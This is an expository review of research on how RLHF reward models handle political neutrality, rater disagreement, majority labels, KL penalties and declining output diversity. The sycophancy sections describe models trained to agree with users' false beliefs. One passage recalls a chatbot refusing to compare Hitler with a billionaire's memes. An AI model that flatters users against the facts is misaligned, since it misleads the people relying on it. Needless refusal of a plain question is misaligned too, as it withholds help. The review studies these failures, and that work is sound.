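The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models from eight companies 30 questions on divisive issues, including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Then 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymized answers, making 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Both Democrats and Republicans saw a slant towards Democratic views in nearly all the models.

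In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers they saw as neutral than to slanted ones. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than other people did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted answers, but on average each party's supporters still preferred a neutral answer to one that favoured their own side.

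In the earlier example about charging drivers to enter a city, pooling two equal and opposite camps of raters produced a five-way tie. If the raters in both camps instead put the balanced answer first, it would win every comparison. It would also have the highest average utility, so a reward model that ranked it first would be correct.

These quality ratings could have another explanation, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. A separate experiment avoids part of this problem by changing the answers themselves. When Westwood and his co-authors instructed models to take a neutral stance, users, particularly Republicans, saw less slant in the answers. Harrison reports that users also considered the neutral answers higher in quality and trusted them more.

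Neutral answers in this study could still be substantive. When asked about the death penalty, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that states remain divided. An Alibaba model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and users saw its answer as left-leaning. People may have valued the fuller coverage as much as the lack of a verdict. But the neutral answers also contained more of the language that critics of chatbots mock, such as "complex" and "careful consideration".

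The study also concerned disputes about values. Hall doesn't recommend neutrality where the evidence is clear, and recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes. The respondents weren't judging answers to train a reward model, so the study doesn't show how reward models score neutral political answers.

### Confidence, length and flattery

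Several results count against a general preference for inoffensive text, which should make reward models favour hedged and reserved responses. The language model judges described earlier preferred responses that complied with contested requests. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF and found that supportive framing influenced the models' scores.

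Confidence can also increase when training discourages length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a public reward model, with and without a penalty for each extra token. Responses averaged 170 tokens at the strongest penalty, compared with 204 without it. The model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

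Lamparth and colleagues attribute the language model's overconfidence to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models' preference for confident wording. Their experiment doesn't separate the two causes, since hedges use up tokens however the reward model scores them. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the reward model alone did not make this language model overconfident. But it did not reward hedging enough to prevent overconfidence when the penalty was applied.

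Flattery is the best-studied trait of this kind. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 to label each response for 24 features, including agreement with the user. With truthfulness and the other features held constant, raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis could not cleanly separate explicit from implicit agreement.

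Bharadwaj and colleagues tested sycophancy with prompts that expressed an opinion, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy. Human raters chose the more agreeable response only about half the time, while language model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. The human raters had not written the prompts, which may matter. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that raters favour agreement more strongly when they judge responses to their own prompts, because they then often share the belief expressed in the prompt.

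### Why agreeing with each user differs from neutrality

Shapira and colleagues explain how training can turn a modest preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share $p$ of the language model's responses agree with it while the rest correct it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. In the idealized solution, training changes the share of agreeing responses by

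$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If half the responses agree at first, and every agreeing response scores 0.4 higher than every correcting one, the share that agrees rises to 60% at $\beta=1$ and 88% at $\beta=5$. If only 1% agree at first, it rises to about 7% at $\beta=5$. Strong optimization also gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even when agreeing responses score lower on average.

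Those rewards come from the raters' votes on pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, agreeing responses get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds in their favour is positive. They can therefore win most of the votes and still get the lower average reward. Suppose they win 60% of the votes on nine pairs out of ten and 1% on the tenth. They win 54% of all votes, but the one large loss makes their average log-odds slightly negative.

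Shapira and colleagues then measured real rewards on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses with public reward models. Correcting responses scored higher on average on most prompts, but agreeing responses did on roughly 30% to 40%. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average and fell on the others.

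Raters' preference for agreement favours whichever side the user takes, not one fixed side of a debate. If one user asks about the charge for driving into the city and says they support it, and another says they oppose it, a sycophantic model argues for the charge to the first and against it to the second. A neutral model gives both users the arguments on each side. Someone who averaged over many conversations might find both models balanced, even though the sycophantic model takes a side in every answer.

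Pooling doesn't average this tendency away. The reward model can't adjust to a rater's own opinion, which is hidden context. But the user's opinion is in the prompt, so the model can learn to reward responses that match it, even from data that covers both sides of every issue.

The same habit can distort measurements of political bias. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that standard questionnaires partly measure how models accommodate the person they infer is asking.

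The results on political neutrality and on sycophancy need not conflict, because they come from different kinds of prompts. Westwood and his co-authors avoided leading questions, so their prompts contained no user opinion for the models to agree with, whereas studies of sycophancy put the user's opinion in the prompt. Raters could want both a balanced answer when the question is open and a supportive one when the user has already taken a position.

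### Which kinds of blandness earn a reward?

People most clearly prefer neutrality on disputed values, but these studies did not test whether reward models do too. People also have a modest preference for typical wording, which may partly reflect real quality. Reward models don't penalize vagueness, while people mostly reject it, at least in answers to technical questions. There is little evidence that reward models favour hedging on factual questions.

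A standard reward model scores one response at a time, without seeing what else the language model would write, so it can't reward homogeneity directly. Homogeneity can only result from a preference for something that many high-scoring responses share, such as typical wording or list structure. On this evidence, strong optimization would tend to produce long, well-organized responses in a warm and confident tone. Readers might well find them formulaic, but this would have little to do with avoiding offence.

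## What is lost before the reward model is trained?

Developers choose which responses to show raters and which votes to keep, and a reward model can learn only from those responses and votes. Either choice can remove a polarizing response from the data, or hide that it divides people, before the reward model is trained.

### Responses that nobody sees

Raters can't vote for a kind of response that the language model supplying the comparisons rarely writes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this happens. (This team is different from both of the Zhang teams mentioned earlier.)

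The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60. One prompt asked for a funny wedding toast for a groom the user used to date. For each prompt, people chose their favourite of four short responses, all written by a Llama model. One was the model's default answer. For the other three, the researchers told the model to vary its answers and then picked from them by hand. They usually chose two at opposite ends of a value dimension and a third that balanced them.

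Most of the sets used one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. When a user asked how to redecorate a living room, the survival response recommended durable, easy-to-clean furniture. The self-expression response included a question about the user's personal style, and the balanced response combined a sense of safety with touches of personality.

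The researchers scored each choice 0 for a traditional or survival response, 0.5 for a balanced one, and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one. They excluded choices of the default answer, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. People's averages fell on both sides of the middle. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their averages leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

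According to the paper, the models' English responses matched the preferences of only 41% of people. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the responses. Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

Chance also explains part of the spread in people's averages. After the researchers removed the default answers, a typical American had only about three choices left on each dimension, so someone choosing at random could easily have an average far from the middle.

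The evidence on what raters get to see is stronger. Raters rarely compare more than four responses at a time. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. If a model writes a traditional response with probability $q$, the chance that four independent samples include at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^4$$

A $q$ of 4% gives the observed 15%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 samples per prompt to reach 60%. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

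### Asking for responses that differ

A model that rarely writes a traditional response can often do so on request. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They do this with a single instruction to write four responses that represent diverse values, without naming the values.

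For example, when a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, four independent samples from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one response welcomed the chat as a needed break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested starting on it for just five minutes, and the fourth said that life isn't all about productivity. Across the survey's prompts, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%.

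The researchers then tested whether models could learn a preference for each value. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations, and had GPT-4o choose the response in each set that best expressed a target value. They trained two Llama models on these choices using four methods, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's responses expressed the value better than the original model's. The table shows the results for the smaller Llama model trained with Direct Preference Optimization. A win rate of 50% means no change.

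| Target value | Independent samples from one model | Independent samples from 21 models | Negatively correlated samples from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Negatively correlated samples gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values by putting examples in its prompt.

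The experiment shows that independent samples often vary too little to teach a preference, even when the judge would express it. We can't tell from this how well training would work with human votes, because GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final verdicts for one value at a time, whereas real raters would disagree about which value to favour. Wider sampling only makes it possible for a traditional response to be among those compared, and its score would still depend on how the votes are combined and which other responses are in the set.

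The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 prompts, which makes the dataset unusually useful for studying disagreement. But the choice of prompts can also keep polarizing responses out. The researchers used a model to generate ready-made prompts and told it to avoid politics, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. These prompts opened about 69% of the conversations. In the rest, raters wrote their own and could bring up politics or religion.

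### Does the balanced response win when people see both sides?

The averages in the YouGov survey clustered around the balanced score of 0.5. Someone could average 0.5 either by choosing balanced responses or by choosing opposite poles equally often, so the averages don't show which people preferred.

A study of political answers gives better evidence. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, then had each person rate four AI responses. Some responses argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The table shows average approval over 20 issues, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column assumes the two sides are the same size.

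| Response | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

People's approval of a balanced response was only about 0.06 lower than their approval of one from their own side, but about 0.21 higher than their approval of one from the other side. On these figures, a one-sided response has higher average approval than the balanced one only if more than 78% of people are on its side.

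Pooling votes could easily hide this. As in the example of the city driving charge, the votes of two equally large, opposing camps would tie, so a reward model would underrate the balanced response. Raters' hesitation could reduce the error, because they would probably hesitate more over a difference of 0.06 than over one of 0.21.

The one-sided responses also had fewer enthusiastic supporters to offset their opponents. Across all the rating questions, participants gave high average scores to 34% of the one-sided responses they saw and 42% of the balanced ones. They gave very low scores to 14% of the one-sided responses and 4% of the balanced ones.

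Some issues were harder to balance. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced response than for one that took their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because there were "not two sides". Westwood and his co-authors, by contrast, found that each party's supporters on average preferred neutral answers even to those that favoured their own side. Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party, which may explain part of the difference. Stray's participants also rated responses one at a time, so the study doesn't show how often people would pick the balanced response if they had to choose between them.

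### Contested items that developers remove

Developers may treat strong disagreement among raters as a sign of careless work and drop the items that cause it. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out responses on which raters disagreed too much. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that the release also gives only combined scores and no record of who the raters were. Outside researchers therefore can't reconstruct the individual votes.

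A simple filter shows what this does to a polarizing response. Suppose a developer collects three ratings per response, on a scale from 1 to 5, and discards the response if any two ratings differ by more than two points. The conventional toast from earlier always passes, because everyone gives it a 3 or a 4. The roast gets a 5 from 70% of people and a 1 from the rest, so it passes only if all three raters happen to agree. The chance of that is

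$$0.7^3+0.3^3=0.37$$

When the roast passes the filter, all three ratings are 5s 93% of the time, so such roasts average 4.7 in the filtered data, although their true average is 3.8. If only 30% of people loved the roast, its true average would be 2.2 and filtering would lower it to 1.3. The filter makes polarizing responses rarer and moves the average ratings of those that remain towards the majority's opinion, so a popular but polarizing response can be overrated.

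Collecting extra ratings doesn't necessarily preserve disagreement. A developer might ask five people and keep the three ratings that agree best. If everyone gives the roast either a 1 or a 5, at least three of the five ratings must match, so this rule always keeps three identical ratings and discards any evidence of a split.

### From three votes against two to a unanimous win

A majority label keeps a contested pair in the data but discards the minority votes, which would limit the gap between the two responses' scores. If five raters split 3–2, training on every vote gives a gap of about 0.41. Training on only the majority label, with the earlier formula's regularization penalty and $\lambda = 0.01$, gives a gap of about 3.9, which implies that 98% of people would choose the winner.

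In practice, a reward model learns from many similar pairs, and the majority of a few raters sometimes disagrees with the majority of the wider population. These disagreements keep the gap smaller. The table shows the gap that fits best when there are many similar pairs, the population splits the same way on each, and different raters judge each one.

| Population split | Every vote kept | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
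|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60:40 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| 70:30 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Hiring more raters per pair makes the exaggeration worse, because the majority of a larger group is more likely to match the population's. Optimization then magnifies the difference. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and the population splits 60:40. At $\beta=5$, the trained model writes the majority's choice about 8 times as often as the other response if the developer kept every vote, and about 46 times as often if the developer kept only the majority vote from each group of five raters.

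This error favours the response the majority chose, so it helps a roast that 70% of people prefer and hurts one that only 40% prefer.

Evidence from hate-speech detection suggests that majority labels make models too confident. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used a dataset in which three people had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on majority labels and another on the share of votes for each label. Both were right about 80% of the time when raters agreed and 58% when they didn't. But on posts that divided raters between "hateful" and "offensive", the majority-label classifier had an average confidence of 71% in its mistakes, compared with 65% for the one trained on vote shares.

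These classifiers aren't reward models, and the test used the majority label as the correct answer. But the pattern resembles the earlier finding that reward models trained on every vote were less confident without being better at detecting disagreement. The minority votes probably weren't all mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words raters highlighted to justify their labels. When two raters disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, their highlighted words overlapped about as much as those of raters who agreed. They apparently noticed the same words but judged them differently.

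### Good responses that lose the vote

A comparison records which response a rater liked better, but not whether the other one was good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let raters in Malaysia accept any number of responses. The paper opens with the question of when the country became independent. Some people would answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

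On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were each accepted by a majority. The paper argues that choosing a single winner hides this support. For example, responses in one of the three positions won on only 14 prompts, although a majority accepted them on 73.

The study had only 20 participants, and three of them judged each prompt, so a majority could be just two people. Its main result, that 79% of prompts had several responses with majority support, is also close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if each decision had been an independent draw with that probability, the figure would have been about 80%. The result therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that the accepted answers reflect distinct cultural perspectives. The counts of winners are also uncertain, because responses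 tied for first place on 44 prompts and the tie-breaking rule determined which one won.

An ordinary reward model gives nearly equal scores to two good responses that split the votes almost evenly, so it doesn't discard the runner-up. The runner-up is mostly lost when the votes are reduced to majority labels or the reward is strongly optimized. Many of these runners-up are consensus responses, since most raters found them acceptable. A method that selects only the single best response can therefore lose inoffensive answers as well as polarizing ones.

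### Who gets to vote

Even a unanimous label can depend on whom the developers hired. Jha used MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each of 10,461 pairs. To avoid breaking ties, the main analysis covered the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. In a similar comparison on another dataset, between a benchmark's creators and experts they had recruited, the rate was 8.5%, but that comparison covered only 246 items.

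The size of the effect depends on how one counts. The 9.2% is about 265 pairs, or 2.5% of the whole dataset. Jha reports the same 2.5% rate for all 10,461 pairs when any disagreement within a group counts as a tie. A different rule for breaking ties raises the rate to 29.8%.

The result also doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers want different things, because each "majority" is only two people. Suppose all four raters came from one population in which 80% prefer the same response. When the raters within each pair agreed with each other, the two pairs would still choose opposite winners 11% of the time. Individual differences alone could account for the observed rate.

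Many of these reversals cancelled out when Jha averaged over the dataset. The six language models in MultiPref ranked in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers supplied the labels. The order may be less stable in longer rankings, where models are closer together. Jha estimates that switching between the two groups would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time.

A reward model learns from individual labels, so it might be more sensitive to the choice of raters than a ranking of six models is. Jha suggests this but did not train any reward models to test it.

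## Are models trained this way blander, and is the reward the cause?

Language models write less varied text after post-training, but little of the evidence ties the change to rewards learned from pooled votes. Much of the loss happens before the reward is used, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example responses. Most studies measure only how similar a model's responses are, which doesn't show whether they are bland, since similar responses can be neutral, partisan, vague or vivid.

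### How optimization magnifies a preference

In the last stage of RLHF, the language model learns to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. The usual objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model writes response $y$, $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is its probability before this stage, and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026.

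At the best solution, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. The quantity $r(y)-\tau\log\left(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\right)$ must therefore be the same for every response, and rearranging gives

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

This is the idealized solution from earlier sections, with $\tau$ in place of $1/\beta$. If 70% of raters prefer the roast to the conventional toast, the roast scores 0.85 higher. With a penalty of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the model writes the roast about 4,800 times as often as the conventional toast. The table gives the odds for other vote splits and penalties.

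| Vote | Penalty 1 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 60:40 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 3,300 to 1 |
| 70:30 | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 | 23 million to 1 |
| 80:20 | 4 to 1 | 1 million to 1 | 1.1 trillion to 1 |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual KL penalty coefficient between 0.01 and 0.1. In theory, a penalty that small lets a response preferred by a clear majority take nearly all the probability.

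This doesn't in itself favour consensus responses, since here the majority likes the roast and the model writes it. But it magnifies mistakes in the ranking. In the earlier example with four toasts, the reward model scored the conventional toast 0.27 above the roast, although raters preferred the roast 7–3. At a penalty of 0.1, that small gap makes the conventional toast about 15 times as likely.

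The formula applies to individual texts, so some variety can survive. If a thousand different roasts get exactly the same reward, the model keeps writing all of them in their original proportions. But real reward models rarely produce exact ties, and a reward gap of 0.3 between two equally good toasts is enough to give the higher-scoring one odds of 20 to 1.

Actual training may stop well short of this solution. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. The table therefore shows the direction in which optimization shifts a model, but only measurements of real models can show the size of the shift.

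### Preference collapse and the matching regularizer

The starting model's tendencies also persist after training, even when the reward model reproduces the votes perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute this to the KL penalty. Suppose voters prefer the roast 70:30, but the starting model writes the conventional toast 99 times as often. A penalty of 1 would reproduce the vote if the model had started out writing both equally often, but here it raises the roast's share only from 1% to 2.3%. A penalty of 0.1 raises it to 98%. A penalty of about 0.16 would give 70%, but another pair of toasts would need a different penalty.

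Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model gives one response almost all the probability and the votes hardly matter. They describe it as a threat to minority preferences, although in the toast example the majority's preference disappears.

To see whether the extreme case is common, they sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model often gave one response a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be the reason, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the text grows.

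That explanation makes a lopsided ratio weaker evidence that a model has lost opinions. If a model can word a long toast in a million ways, each wording is rare even if the model writes long toasts half the time. A lopsided ratio between two exact texts therefore doesn't show that the model no longer produces the kind of response the rarer text represents.

Xiao and colleagues looked for a replacement penalty that would make the model reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. Suppose the objective adds a term $R(\pi(y))$ to the reward. At the best solution, $r(y)+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ is the same for every response. A 70:30 preference leads to a 70:30 output only if $\log\pi(y)$ equals $r(y)$ plus a constant, so the new term has to satisfy

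$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\log\pi+\text{constant}$$

The solution is $R(\pi)=-\log\pi$, ignoring terms that make no difference. Its average over the model's responses is the entropy of the model's output, so the new objective rewards variety directly and no longer depends on the starting model.

With real text, this can produce mostly nonsense, because nonsensical responses vastly outnumber sensible ones. If there were a million nonsensical responses for every sensible one, each scoring 10 points lower, about 98% of the output would be nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the matching term only to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

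In the paper's main comparison, this version brought Llama-2-7B closer to the reward model's preferences on sampled pairs, cutting the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57. But its responses became less varied by the paper's own measure, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, and their average length more than doubled. The test used the reward model as the standard, so it doesn't show whether the outputs matched what people wanted.

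Slocum and colleagues later proposed a more adjustable method. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities, the cross-entropy (how improbable the new model's responses were under the starting model) and the entropy. They give the two separate weights, $\tau_C$ for cross-entropy and $\tau_H$ for entropy, and the solution becomes

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y)^{\tau_C/\tau_H}\,e^{r(y)/\tau_H}$$

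With both weights at 0.1, the method is ordinary RLHF. Raising the entropy weight to 0.2 turns the 70:30 vote into odds of 69 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. At an entropy weight of 1, the model reproduces the vote, apart from any remaining influence of the starting model.

They tested a version of this method on Mistral 7B, using comparisons from HH-RLHF. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the model trained with ordinary Direct Preference Optimization kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature produced more variety but also strings of non-words. Doubling the entropy weight relative to the cross-entropy weight produced varied, mostly fluent stories.

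Quality fell when the entropy weight rose much further, so Slocum and colleagues recommend a setting between ordinary RLHF and full proportionality. They suggest that some disagreement among raters is random error, which a model should not reproduce. For example, if 30% of raters missed a wrong date, few people would want a chatbot to give that date 30% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty is to blame. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that developers commonly add it to preserve diversity, which the reward doesn't account for. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward and argues that the penalty merely opposes it. The formula partly supports both views. Without the penalty, a perfectly optimized model would write only the preferred response, even if the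 preference were just 51:49, so the penalty does help. But the same weight controls both variety and closeness to the starting model, so a developer can't increase one without the other.

### Which stage of training removes variety?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of supervised and RLHF models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B, now several generations old, to summarize Reddit posts, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

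Because the RLHF model started from the supervised one, this design isolates the last training stage well, but it doesn't separate the reward from the algorithm that optimizes it. Another of their tests partly does. They had the supervised model write 16 summaries for each post and used the same reward model to pick the best. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary supervised summaries, while the RLHF model's were less varied. The reward model alone therefore can't explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts were more alike.

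Other results from the study are less tidy:

- A measure of whether summaries contradicted or implied one another showed no meaningful difference between the supervised and RLHF models.
- Initial tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference in diversity either, possibly because the measures suit short texts.
- A larger KL penalty reduced diversity further, although the formula predicts that it should bring the model back towards the more varied supervised one.

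The study measured how similar the summaries were, not how bland they were. Sixteen summaries of the same post should be somewhat alike, and a model that reliably includes the main point will produce less varied summaries than one that often misses it.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, compared models with people on two tasks. In the first, people chose which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person answered twice, so the researchers could separate differences between people from inconsistency in each person's answers. In the second, people judged which of two concepts was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

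Researchers tested ten open models on two tasks, one of them about colour, and simulated different people by giving the models personas, unrelated text or higher temperatures. No model came close to human diversity on the colour task, and only a few models without preference training reached it on the other. Versions trained on human or AI preferences were usually at least as uniform as their counterparts without that training, although some Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature.

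Some of those counterparts were base models, and others were already instruction-tuned. Only comparisons with the instruction-tuned models separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning. Some of the preferences also came from AI systems instead of human voters. The tasks test whether a model can stand in for a varied population, which is different from whether its answers are bland, since a model that always links "chalk" with white is still giving a good answer.

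Supervised fine-tuning can cause a similar failure without any preference data. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) prompted GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When prompted to return A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it returned A in all 200 calls, although it gave the right proportions when prompted to describe the same distribution.

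They then compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five such tasks. They measured error by total variation distance, the smallest share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For example, always answering A when the target is 70% A and 30% B gives an error of 0.30.

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
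| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's error more than doubled, although its developers describe supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF stage. Jang and colleagues could test each training stage of another model family, OLMo-2. The error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training with Direct Preference Optimization, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which checks answers automatically. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training each account for a little over 40% of the total increase.

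These results show that a model can settle on one answer without a reward, though preference training can strengthen this tendency. They provide little evidence about blandness, because the number 42 is no more inoffensive than 57. Settling on one answer is also often what the user wants, since most people who ask a question aren't trying to sample from a population.

### One family, followed stage by stage

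The best evidence on ordinary text comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The researchers studied Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released the data and the model from each training stage. Its Think models reason at length before answering, and its Instruct models answer directly. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning, excluding the Think models' reasoning.

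The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both cases. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think model's steep drop to its training on the outputs of only two other models. The Instruct model started from the Think model's supervised version and trained on responses from more varied sources, which restored about two fifths of the lost diversity. Preference training then removed much of that gain.

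The order of the stages affects how much diversity each one appears to remove. The Think model had little diversity left by the time of preference training, so the small effect of that stage doesn't show that it would have removed little if it had come first. The preference data also differed between the two models, which makes their results harder to compare.

Another set of models skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference training and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. They lost more when the reward defined success more narrowly, keeping 88% with a reward for working code and 99% with a reward for following instructions. So optimizing a reward doesn't have to make a model uniform. But these models were much less accurate than the fully trained ones, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

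The reinforcement learning stages used automatic checks, and the preference stage relied largely on synthetic comparisons, some judged by GPT models. The study can show that imitation accounts for much of the variety lost in this family. But because none of the rewards came from a model of pooled human votes, how much a standard human-feedback reward would have removed remains unknown from this study.

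Some of the drop in variety is an improvement, because the models give fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated wrong answers from correct ones on six tasks and checked whether the correct answers alone had become more alike. On one coding test, narrowing among correct solutions explained less than 10% of the drop in variety, and the rest came from eliminating errors. On a test of following formatting instructions, narrowing among correct answers explained 83% of the drop.

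Creative writing comes closer to what people mean by blandness. For a typical story prompt, the base model's 16 attempts contained the equivalent of 6.9 clearly different stories, while the trained models' attempts contained about 2.6. A language model judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The Think model's vocabulary became more varied even as its stories grew more alike in meaning, so a reader might find one story lively and notice the formula only after reading several.

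### How similar are different models?

Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies give similar responses. For *Artificial Hivemind*, which also includes the rating study discussed earlier, they had 25 models each write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the similarity of each pair, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

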